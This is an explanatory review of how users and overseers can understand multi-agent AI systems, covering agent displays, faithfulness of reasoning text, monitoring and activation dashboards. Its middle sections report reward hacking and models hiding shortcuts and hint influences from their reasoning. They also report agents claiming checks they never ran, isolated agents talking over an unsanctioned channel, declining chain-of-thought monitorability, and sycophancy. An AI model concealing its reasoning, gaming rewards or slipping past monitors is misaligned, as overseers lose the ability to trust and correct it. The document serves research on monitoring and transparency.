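Developers have a stronger reason to see separate agents, because they can repair the one that failed. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at a multinational company who worked with multi-agent systems for *XAGEN*. Most were developers, but two were specialists in other fields with little AI expertise. Interviewees wanted to know which agent had caused a failure and which deserved credit for a success. One said that perhaps only two agents in a group of five had changed anything. Another had seen agents carry on to the end of a task "even though nothing went right".

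The researchers then built XAGEN, which draws a run as a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. The boxes light up in turn as events reach the log. When an agent finishes a task, a language model judge compares the output with a goal set in advance, then gives a score and an explanation. A ring on the flowchart shows the average success rate over past runs. Users can comment on an output, and the judge takes their comments into account. They can also edit an agent's instructions and run the whole system again.

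Eight people from the researchers' own organisation compared XAGEN with raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard. They had to improve two sets of agents that the researchers had deliberately configured badly. One set redesigned a webpage, and the other summarised earlier research on a topic. Participants rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best, and three said the judge had pointed them to the agent responsible or to likely problems.

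The paper concludes that XAGEN made it easier to locate failures and attribute them to particular agents, but this conclusion is based on ratings and comments from people who may have wanted to be kind to their colleagues' tool. The researchers did not measure how often people identified the right agent or how long it took, although they plan to. They also had not yet tested how well the judge performs. Some participants copied its reasons straight into the agents' new instructions, so if the judge attributed a failure to the wrong agent, users could end up changing one that was working.

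Even a perfect record may not identify one agent as being at fault. In the trip example, the coordinating agent requests a hotel price without mentioning taxes, and the hotel agent returns a price that excludes them. A judge that compared each agent's output with its instructions could pass both, although the trip is over budget. The problem is in the request, so a display would reveal it only if it showed the request as well as the agents' names.

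Developers can test such an explanation by changing one thing and running the agents again. AGDebugger, another developer tool, lets them return to an earlier message, edit it and restart the agents from that point. If adding "including taxes" to the request produced $505, the wording was probably part of the cause. One rerun is weak evidence, though, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The traveller can't use this method once the agents have paid for real bookings.

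### The whole group or every member

Research on robot groups offers stricter tests of whether people need to see each member. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) asked people to supervise four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group looked for possible sites and then moved to one, much as a bee colony chooses a new hive. Each person tried to steer each group towards the best site in range, for example by telling it to investigate one site or abandon another.

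One display showed all 800 drones as coloured marks moving over a map. The other showed each group as a box with four parts, one each for drones that were undecided, favoured a site, had committed to one or were moving there. Each part grew brighter as more drones entered that state. Twenty-eight people used each display.

Every minute, the researchers asked a question about the groups or the sites, such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" Other questions tested whether people understood the support for a site or could predict whether that support would fall. Each person completed one trial in which the drones could decide themselves and another in which the person had to make the final choice. The table shows the share of correct answers.

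| Type of question | Drones decide, every drone shown | Drones decide, groups shown | Person decides, every drone shown | Person decides, groups shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening | 59% | 92% | 80% | 94% |
| What it means | 72% | 88% | 65% | 91% |
| What will happen next | 65% | 90% | 52% | 77% |
| All questions | 65% | 90% | 68% | 87% |

These differences are very large. The published averages and standard deviations imply an effect size (d) of about 1.6 when the drones could decide and 1.4 when the person did. People with the group display also chose the best site more often and took about 20 seconds less per decision on average.

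The results for workload were less consistent. When the person made the final choice, overall workload was lower with the group display (51 out of 100, compared with 60). When the drones could decide for themselves, overall workload did not differ significantly between the displays, but people found the group display more mentally demanding. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that people had to do more to work out what the hidden drones were doing.

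The comparison has several weaknesses. The two sets of participants came from different universities, and those with the group display completed an extra trial with another version of the task, which gave some of them more practice. Both displays had pop-up windows with exact figures, and more than half of the questions relied on the windows about sites. The researchers think people with the group display did better partly because they kept these windows open. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the exact figures rather than from hiding the drones.

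The task also suited a group display because the drones were interchangeable. Nobody needed to know which of 200 drones had found a site, but a traveller might need to know whether the hotel agent or the payment tool had supplied a figure. The drone operators needed information about groups because they gave orders to groups. The better lesson for software agents may be to show users whatever they have to make decisions about.

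Hiding individual members isn't always an improvement, either. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people used one of four displays to predict the future state of a robot swarm. People estimated the swarm's spatial features most accurately with two of the displays, one showing every robot's position and heading and the other showing an ellipse for the whole swarm. The ellipse display put far less on the screen.

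### When two people share the robots

A user may need to know what other people are doing as well as what the agents are doing. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 students who worked in pairs. Each pair used tablets to direct nine real robots, which had to move six objects to a goal area within eight minutes.

The pairs played four times, each time with a different display. One gave no feedback. Another put each robot's current task and direction on its image in the camera view, along with the teammate's commands. A third showed icons of the robots and objects at the edges of the screen, with a log of the teammate's last three actions. The fourth combined the previous two.

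| What was measured | Displays in order, best first |
|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding of the teammate's intentions | Combined, edges, on the robots, none |
| Self-rated understanding of the robots | On the robots, edges, combined, none |
| Points scored | No significant difference (p = 0.135) |

People rated their understanding of the robots higher with any feedback than with none. But they rated it lower with the combined display than with either of its parts alone. They still ranked the combined display first overall.

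None of this produced a significant gain in points. Patel and colleagues suggest that practice hid any effect, because pairs improved from game to game. With only nine pairs, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. The ratings can't establish whether people understood more, since the researchers did not test whether people were right about what the robots or their teammates were doing.

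Participants in this experiment could lock an object to signal that they intended to work on it, and their teammate then saw a red icon. A similar feature would suit software agents that several people share. If the traveller and a colleague both used the same assistant, a note that the colleague was already choosing a hotel could prevent a double booking. A display that showed only the agents would omit this note, because it concerns a person's intent.

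### When several agents agree

Several named agents that reach the same conclusion might persuade a user more than one agent would. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after several other people had all given the same wrong answer aloud, and they repeated that answer in about a third of such trials. Software agents may exert less pressure than people do, because users don't have to contradict them face to face, but a user could still take their agreement as evidence.

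The experiments covered earlier give only indirect evidence on whether users need to see the separate agents. In the avatar experiment, one participant saw the agents' agreement as a reason for trust, though average ratings did not differ significantly. In the hiring experiment, three lines of argument were no more persuasive than brief reasoning, but all three came from one assistant rather than three named agents.

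How much the traveller should learn from agreement depends on whether the agents could have made the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the $420 includes taxes, and each agent answers that question correctly 80% of the time. If one agent reports that taxes are included, it is right 80% of the time. If three agents work independently and all report this, the chance that they are right is

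0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%

If all three rely on the same search page and interpret it in the same way, they are still right only 80% of the time. Real agents may fall between these extremes. Let c be the share of cases in which all three repeat a single answer, while in the remaining cases they work independently. When all three report that taxes are included, the chance that they are right is

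P = (0.8c + 0.8³(1 − c)) / (c + (0.8³ + 0.2³)(1 − c))

| Share of cases with a repeated answer (c) | Chance that three agreeing agents are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% |
| 100% | 80.0% |

When the agents repeat a single answer in only 10% of cases, the chance of a shared error roughly triples, from 1.5% to 4.8%.

Overlap can arise when agents read the same page, see one another's answers before giving their own, or run on the same language model and misread a page in the same way. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists "shared blind spots and repeated mistakes" among the ways multi-agent systems fail. Giving agents different names and roles does not remove these causes. If a "budget checker" receives the $420 figure from the hotel agent and confirms that the total is under $900, it has checked only the addition, not whether the $420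 is correct.

An interface could help by showing how many sources the agents used as well as how many agents agreed. With the label "Three agents, one page", the traveller could see that the agreement means little. Agreement labelled "Two agents, search page and final page" would be better evidence. The software would need to record which pages each agent had used and which messages it had received before answering. A single account of the task could include the same count without presenting the agents individually.

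Separate agents are most useful when the user wants different opinions. Perspectra, which Liu and colleagues (2026) tested with 18 people writing research proposals, shows a debate between agents as an online forum. Users can question a particular agent, follow several threads and see the arguments on a map. Compared with a group chat, the forum led people to think critically more often and more deeply, and to revise their proposals more often. Both displays had several agents, so the benefit came from how the forum organised the discussion. More revisions don't necessarily mean better proposals, but the study provides some evidence that visible agents can prompt people to question what they read.

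### From ten agents to a thousand

A screen can show ten named agents, and a user could learn what each one does. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might exchange messages, while a thousand form 499,500. If a thousand agents each sent one message a minute, a user who took ten seconds to read each message would need about 167 minutes to read one minute's messages.

A large system therefore needs something like the group display for the drones. It might show "940 working, 55 finished, 5 failed" and let the user open any of these groups. But totals can hide a single serious mistake. If one agent books a non-refundable room in the wrong city, the finished count only rises from 55 to 56. One drone's mistake has little effect when the drones choose a site together, but one agent with a payment tool can spend the whole budget. Payments would need their own lines, as in any summary.

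Agents can also influence each other through channels the software doesn't record, such as a shared file. A diagram of their messages would then show no arrow between them. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that two agents reached the same answer independently.

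## Whether displayed reasoning is true to what the agent did

Even with a record of every message between agents, the traveller would rely on the model's own account for much of the display. Suppose the assistant reports, "I chose the $412 flight because it lands before the opening session, and I checked the hotel's total." This report could be untrue in several ways, each needing a different check.

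| What might not match | Example from the trip |
|---|---|
| The reasoning text and the computation behind the answer | The text gives the arrival time as the reason, but the model picked the flight because it came first in the list |
| The reasoning text and the summary on the screen | The text doubts that $420 includes taxes, but the summary says "Hotel found, $420" |
| The agent's claims and the tools' records | The agent says it checked the hotel's final price, but no tool call opened that page |

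### What faithful reasoning means

Reasoning text is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful text as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. Faithful text can still contain bad reasoning. If the assistant misread the time of the opening session, chose a flight on that basis and reported this reasoning, the text would be faithful even though the choice was wrong.

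Some reasoning text helps produce the model's answer. For example, a model may write "412 + 420 = 832" and then compare the 832 with a budget. Other text only justifies an answer the model had already chosen. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction. A reader usually can't tell the two kinds apart, because they can look the same on a screen.

Researchers can test whether the displayed reasoning influenced a choice by changing a step and letting the model continue. For example, they might replace "lands before the opening session" with "lands after the opening session". If the model still picks the $412 flight every time, the stated reason probably had little to do with the choice. If the choice reliably changes, the text is more likely to be connected to the decision, though it could still leave out something else that mattered.

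### How the hint test works

Researchers use the hint test to check whether a model's displayed reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In an invented example, researchers ask the assistant 100 times to choose between the two flights. It picks the $412 flight 90 times and the $365 flight 10 times. They then add a sentence to the request: "A colleague who is good at this would take the $365 flight." Another 100 runs give these results:

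| Choice with the hint | Reasoning mentions the colleague | Reasoning doesn't mention the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| $365 flight | 12 | 38 |
| $412 flight | 8 | 42 |

The assistant now picks the $365 flight 50 times instead of 10, so the hint changed about 40 choices. In 38 of the 50 runs, the reasoning doesn't mention the colleague. Up to 10 of those might have ended the same way without the hint, so in at least 28 runs the hint changed the choice and the reasoning doesn't mention it.

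The hint doesn't seem to have affected the 42 runs in the bottom right cell, so not mentioning it in those runs isn't a failure. The hint changed only about 40 choices, so the 20% mention rate across all 100 runs doesn't mean that the assistant hid the hint's influence 80% of the time.

The test can detect only the influences that researchers plant. When an agent books a real trip, nobody has comparison runs in which the airline's page has no advert or lists the flights in a different order.

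### What hint tests have found

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to reason at length, and counted only the runs in which the hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those runs and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in 9,154 runs. The main experiment used multiple-choice questions with a hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hint was either a tag marking that answer as "verified" or a statement that a usually correct user believed it. Mehta compared three sets of instructions.

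| Instructions to the model | Runs | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| The same, with a notice that someone is monitoring the reasoning | 1,911 | 21.8% |
| The same as the first, with an order to look for hints and report them | 1,969 | 100% |

The 20.7% figure has the weakness described above because it covers every run that contained a hint. In one of Mehta's examples, a tag gives the wrong meaning of "GDP". The model ignores the tag, answers correctly and doesn't mention it. Mehta uses this example to illustrate the main finding, but the reasoning may not have left out anything that affected the answer.

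The paper's counts give a better estimate. With the first two sets of instructions, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 382 of 3,819 runs (10%). Those 382 runs were at least 32% of the runs in which models chose the hinted answer, though some may have been ordinary mistakes that the hint didn't cause. Hidden influence was therefore less common than the headline figure suggests, but common enough to matter to someone who relies on the displayed reasoning.

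Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. After the first set of instructions, they said yes 99.4% of the time, and Mehta concludes that they had left it out deliberately. The evidence for this is weak, because the question itself suggests there was a hint and the models could reread the original text before answering. The paper also lists 317 runs in which a model followed the hint and then denied it, which conflicts with the rates at which models said yes, since those allow for only about 33 denials.

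Ordering the models to report hints had drawbacks. In 220 runs without any hint, they appeared to report one 68.2% of the time. Part of this may come from the scoring, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted "I see no hints" as a report. In a separate comparison, models given the order were less accurate (27.7% versus 43.6%) and followed the misleading hint more often (53.2% versus 29.5%). The questions were not matched between the groups, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a traveller can't assume that adding "tell me everything that influenced you" will make the account more reliable.

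Hints about a user's opinion are especially relevant to agents because people often tell agents what they prefer. Models followed these hints 45.5% of the time and mentioned them 43.6% of the time. They followed hints that cited an authority, such as a textbook, almost as often (40.9%) but mentioned them far more (71.8%). *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models mentioned a user's opinion in 17% to 47% of cases and a leaked answer in 1% to 3%. If the traveller says they like an airline, the assistant might choose it for that reason but write only about arrival times.

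These percentages depend heavily on the model and the setup. In Mehta's main experiment, GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. A later experiment used only some of the models, and its average with ordinary instructions was much higher, at 51.4%.

### When training penalises what a model writes

Training can make reasoning text less faithful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. If the scoring also penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can improve its score either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

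Google found a small training run in which such a penalty had been applied by accident, and discussed the run when it released Gemini 4 Argon (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

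Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Displays could create a similar pressure. If a company let users rate the reasoning they saw and trained its model on the ratings, the model could learn to write reasoning that people like. If users saw only a summary, they wouldn't be rating the original reasoning, but they would have to rely on the summary being accurate.

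### Why long tasks leave more evidence

Defenders of reasoning text accept that it is incomplete but argue that models can't solve some problems without it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. On a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text contains steps that the answer depends on. For example, a model can choose between two flights without writing anything, but it would probably need written working to find the cheapest valid combination of 14 flights and 25 hotels, each with its own taxes, because it would have to compare 350 totals.

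A second argument is that models have trouble controlling this text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this as reassuring, because a model that can't keep a subject out of its reasoning will find it hard to hide that subject from a reader.

Both arguments have become weaker since then. In December, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier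 models was an estimated 6 minutes.

AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled when the text ran to tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes help a model reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers were already saying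 in September that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

For the traveller, the same display can become less informative when the company replaces the model behind it. The new model might write a shorter and clearer explanation because it does more of the work without writing it down. Reasoning text is still most informative when a task needs long reasoning, but models can now do more work without it.

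### Whether summaries keep doubts and mistakes

Many products show a summary and hide the full reasoning, so users can't check the summary against it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a security flaw that let researchers recover hidden reasoning from commercial models. The researchers compared the recovered reasoning with the displayed summaries in two small sets of 18 and 15 traces. One summary kept only the model's remarks about formatting, so it gave readers almost no idea how the model reached its answer.

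Such small samples can't show how often summaries fail in this way, or whether they usually keep doubts, errors and changes of plan. The reader experiments described earlier don't show this either, because they measured how people responded to summaries, not what the summaries left out. Some hidden reasoning is also illegible or in a language other than English, so a program's summary of it may be guesswork.

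In a direct and fairly simple test, researchers would mark every doubt, error and change of plan in the full text, then check which of them appear in the summary. They would also check whether the summary contains statements that have no basis in the text. Suppose the trip's reasoning contains four doubts, two corrected errors and one change of plan, and the summary keeps one doubt and the change of plan. A score of two out of seven would treat all the items as equally important. But a corrected arithmetic error no longer matters to the traveller, while the doubt about hotel taxes involves $85. Researchers should therefore give a separate score to the items that could change the user's decision.

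Omissions from the reasoning and from its summary compound. If the reasoning mentions an influence in 30% of the runs where it mattered, and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the user will see it in only 15% of those runs.

Developers can at least ask for better summaries. *GenMem* (2026), a system that summarises agents' past runs for agents to reuse, instructs its summarising model not to invent tools, sources, calculations or evidence. The model must record remaining risks even when a run succeeded, and if a run contains only a final answer, it must mark the run as "low-evidence" and not describe a procedure that nobody observed. These rules would also suit summaries written for people. But a model may not follow its instructions, so developers would still need to compare its summaries with the original text.

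### Checking an agent's claims against tool records

Claims about actions are easier to check, because software can compare them with the tools' records without knowing how the model reached its answer. An interface could do this in four steps.

1. It splits the agent's message into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it works out what record should exist if the claim is true. "I paid $412" should have a receipt from the payment tool, and "I checked the hotel's final price" should have a tool call that opened the final page.
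3. It searches the run for that record and compares the details, such as the amount, the recipient and the order number.
4. It shows the claim with a label that gives its source and says whether a record supports it.

Ordinary code can compare an amount with a receipt, but splitting free text into claims usually takes a language model, which can misread the text. Developers could make checking easier by requiring the agent to attach a tool call's identifier to each claim. Code could then confirm that the call exists, that it succeeded and that the reply contains the claimed figure. A real identifier does not establish the claim by itself, because an agent could attach the hotel search's identifier to a claim about the final price.

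For the trip, the labels might look like this:

| Line on the screen | Source | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Flight paid, $412 | Payment tool | Matches the receipt for order 118 |
| Hotel, $420 for three nights | Hotel search page | Matches the page, which doesn't mention taxes |
| Total, $832 | Calculated by code | Correct sum of the two prices above |
| "I checked the hotel's final price" | Agent's statement | No record that the agent opened the final page |
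| "I chose this flight because it lands before the opening session" | Agent's statement | The arrival time matches the airline's data, but records can't confirm the reason |

The last two lines both come from the agent, but the interface should treat them differently. The claim about the final price has no supporting record. If the log covers every page the agent opened, the claim is false. If an outside agent handled the hotel and kept its work private, nobody can confirm the claim, but it could still be true. No tool records why a model made a choice, so the interface can check the facts in the agent's reason for choosing the flight but shouldn't mark the whole sentence as verified.

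Claims that something doesn't exist need more evidence. "No cheaper flight arrives in time" is true of the agent's search only if none of the 14 round trips it received was cheaper and arrived in time. Even then, the fare service may not have listed every flight. Software can check the narrower claim "No cheaper flight among the 14 found arrives in time."

The software that received the tool's reply should write the source label. If the model writes "source: payment tool", the label is only another statement by the model. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log, or it could change the evidence for its own claims. Even an unedited log can be wrong about the outside world, as the food order with the missing item showed.

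Reviewers can use records of an agent's actions together with its reasoning text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. For example, an agent might write in its reasoning that it will guess a price, and the log would show whether it later looked the price up.

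### What a reader can infer from reasoning text

As with an agent's checks of its own work, an admission in the reasoning is usually stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an agent guesses a price in 200 of 1,000 runs and admits it in its reasoning in 120 of them. In the other 800 runs, its reasoning wrongly mentions a guess 8 times. When the reasoning mentions a guess, the chance that the agent made one is 120 / 128 = 94%. When it doesn't, the chance falls from 20% to 80 / 872 = 9%, which is somewhat reassuring but far from proof that the agent didn't guess.

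If training then taught the model to mention only 40 of its 200 guesses, the chance that it had guessed when the text mentioned no guess would rise to 160 / 952 = 17%. The traveller would then learn very little from reading the text and finding nothing wrong. Google's training run suggests a less extreme change, since the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end.

The traveller therefore has good reason to check the hotel price when the agent writes, "I couldn't open the final page, so I'll use $420." They can also correct any misunderstanding in the text, whether or not it affected the choice. But they can't assume that the agent ran a check just because it says it did, or that nothing else influenced the choice just because the text gives only one reason.

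Users also can't assume that removing the stated reason would change the result. Suppose an assistant says it picked a $412 flight for its arrival time, but actually picked it because it came first in the list. Telling the assistant that the arrival time doesn't matter might make no difference. Before anyone pays, the traveller could ask again in a new conversation with the flights in the opposite order. If the assistant now prefers a $365 flight and gives an equally good reason for it, the traveller should compare the two flights themselves.

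## Showing users measurements of a model's internal state

An assistant's stated reason may leave out what drove its choice, but software can read the model's activations as it works and turn them into a chart, a percentage or a sentence. Supporters want users to see these measurements beside the model's own account. For example, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) argue in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* that a model can be sycophantic, putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, without any sign of this in its wording. Their measurement is also ready before the model starts its reply, so an interface could show a warning before the reply appears.

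### Finding the direction of a trait

A model's activation at one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers have found that many traits correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, moving the activation one way makes the model more sycophantic, and moving it the opposite way makes the model more honest. Karny and colleagues find the direction for each trait in five steps.

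1. A language model writes five pairs of opposed instructions. For empathy, one instruction in a pair asks for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. The model under study answers 40 questions under each of the ten instructions, which gives 400 answers, and software records its activations.
3. Another language model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers discard answers that don't match their instruction.
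4. Software averages the activations within each answer, then across all the answers on each side.
5. It subtracts the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait. The result is the trait vector, v.

To score a new moment in a conversation, the software takes the activation a at the end of the user's latest message and projects it onto the trait vector:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products, and ‖v‖² is the squared length of v.

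Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for sycophantic answers and (0, 1) for honest ones. Then v = (4, 2) and ‖v‖² = 16 + 4 = 20. A new activation of (2, 1) scores (2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.5. The honest average scores 0.1 and the sycophantic average scores 1.1, so the new activation is 40% of the way from the honest average to the sycophantic one.

An activation of (1, 3) also scores 0.5, because the projection ignores everything at right angles to v. A score of zero need not be neutral. In this example, the point halfway between the two averages scores 0.6, and an interface that labelled every positive score "sycophantic" would apply that label to the average honest answer. Karny and colleagues choose labels by sign. They first rescale each trait using the most extreme scores from simulated conversations, but a score of zero stays at zero.

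They checked the scores with instructions that another model had written to express each trait at ten levels of strength. The scores rose almost in a straight line with the level (R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits, where 1 is a perfect fit). Users' messages affected some scores more than others. In simulated chats with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages designed to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

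### Chatbots that people designed themselves

The same researchers had tried an earlier version of the method with 80 people in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). Each person designed a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions that set its behaviour. Participants predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy. Then 42 of them saw a "sunburst", a circular chart with a wedge for each trait that extends further out for higher scores. The others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their bot and could revise the prompt.

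People's predictions differed from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. Their predictions still rose and fell with the scores (the correlation for empathy was 0.68), so they had some idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse rating scale may have made people look less accurate than they were.

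Some of the scores also measured their traits poorly. In a check like the one described above, R² was 0.34 for hallucination and about 0.56 for sycophancy, compared with 0.73 to 0.90 for five other traits, including empathy. The finding that people underestimate sycophancy therefore depends on one of the weaker vectors.

Seeing the chart did not change how people designed their chatbots. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. Yet people who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. They also trusted their chatbot more (5.60 compared with 5.13, d = 0.46), although the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. Because participants made their predictions before they saw the chart, the study couldn't show whether the chart would have improved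 those predictions.

### A chart that changes during the conversation

The 2026 study tested prediction more directly, with 246 participants. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and six pairs of traits: empathetic or unempathetic, sophisticated or simplistic, robotic or human-like, romantic or platonic, toxic or respectful, and sycophantic or honest.

Each person took part in two sessions, one with a conventional assistant and one with a bold persona that was willing to role-play. In each session, they read the chatbot's system prompt, rated the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to three displays:

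- 81 people saw only definitions of the traits.
- 85 people saw a sunburst calculated from the system prompt, which stayed the same throughout the chat.
- 80 people saw a sunburst that changed after each of their messages. A panel traced one trait across the conversation, and a notice such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" named the trait that had just changed most.

The researchers converted each rating r to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared it with the model's score s for the same trait. A person's error was

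error = √( (1/6) × Σ (rₜ − sₜ)² )

where the sum covers the six traits. People with either chart made smaller errors than people with only the definitions. A negative d in the table means less error.

| When people rated the traits | Scores used for comparison | Either chart compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | From the system prompt alone | d = −0.49 |
| After the chat | From the system prompt alone | d = −0.34 |
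| After the chat | At the last turn | d = −0.35 |
| After the chat | Average over the conversation | d = −0.36 |

People's final ratings were closer to the average scores with the changing chart than with the static one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). The researchers treated this as the main measure because they had asked people to judge the whole conversation, but they had not preregistered their hypotheses. The two charts did not differ significantly when the researchers compared the final ratings with the scores from the system prompt or the last turn. Having a chart helped mainly in chats with the role-playing persona, whose scores changed more from one message to the next.

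People who had seen no chart became more confident that they could predict the model (up 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, p = 0.046), while people who had seen one showed no significant rise. Karny and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the charts temper overconfidence. The evidence is thin, because a significant rise in one group but not in the others doesn't establish that the groups differed.

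### What counted as the right answer

The experiment used the model's own activation scores as the correct answers, and the charts displayed those same scores. People with a chart could see the relevant scores when they rated the traits before the chat, so the largest effect in the table mainly shows that they could read the chart. The paper describes this comparison as primarily a comprehension check.

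Karny and colleagues argue that the final ratings are different, because people had to combine information from the whole conversation and couldn't copy one reading. That is fair, but someone can estimate an average from a series of readings without understanding how the chatbot behaves. People with the changing chart also reported consulting it more for their final ratings than people with the static chart did.

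One participant looked at the changing chart but decided to judge the chatbot by its replies, called it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score was below zero on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error, though they also noted that the replies read as supportive. The rating may have been right about how the chatbot treated the person. The score could have picked up something hidden in the model, or its zero point could have been in the wrong place.

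In another case, a participant's reading of the text supported the scores. The participant was shown a static chart indicating mild empathy but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The chatbot's later empathy scores, which the participant never saw, had fallen to about −0.5.

In the first session, when nobody had a chart, people's errors grew after they talked to the chatbot, from 0.57 to 0.63 with the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 with the role-playing persona. The researchers conclude that seeing a model's output doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the scores were a poor guide to the behaviour people could see.

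The study therefore shows that people without technical training can learn to read a display of activations and follow it over ten minutes. To show that these people can also predict the chatbot's behaviour, researchers would need an outcome that doesn't come from the activations. They could hide the chart, ask people whether the chatbot will accept a false claim in their next message, and then check its reply. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this kind of test to explanations that models write about themselves.

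### TalkTuner and the model's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an earlier project that did compare its readings with facts outside the model. TalkTuner shows what a chatbot's activations indicate about the person using it. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes on thousands of synthetic conversations to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard shows the leading estimate for each as a percentage. Users can also set an estimate to 0% or 100%, which changes the activations, and ask for a new answer.

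These controls changed the chatbot's answers in surprising ways. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A traveller without the dashboard would have seen fewer options without knowing why.

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what users had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even a wrong reading could explain the chatbot's behaviour. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female.

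Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day itinerary after lowering the socioeconomic setting. Ten people linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its inferences about them were correct, a more discerning response than the general rise in trust in the first sunburst study. But five were uncomfortable seeing these inferences, and seven worried about privacy.

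Chen and colleagues compare their dashboard to early fuel gauges, which swung wildly as a car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel left. The comparison suits readings that users can check, such as the model's estimate of their age, but users can't check a reading of the model's sycophancy in the same way. Most participants were students and researchers, and the study did not test whether the dashboard helped them predict answers they hadn't yet seen.

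### Turning activations into words

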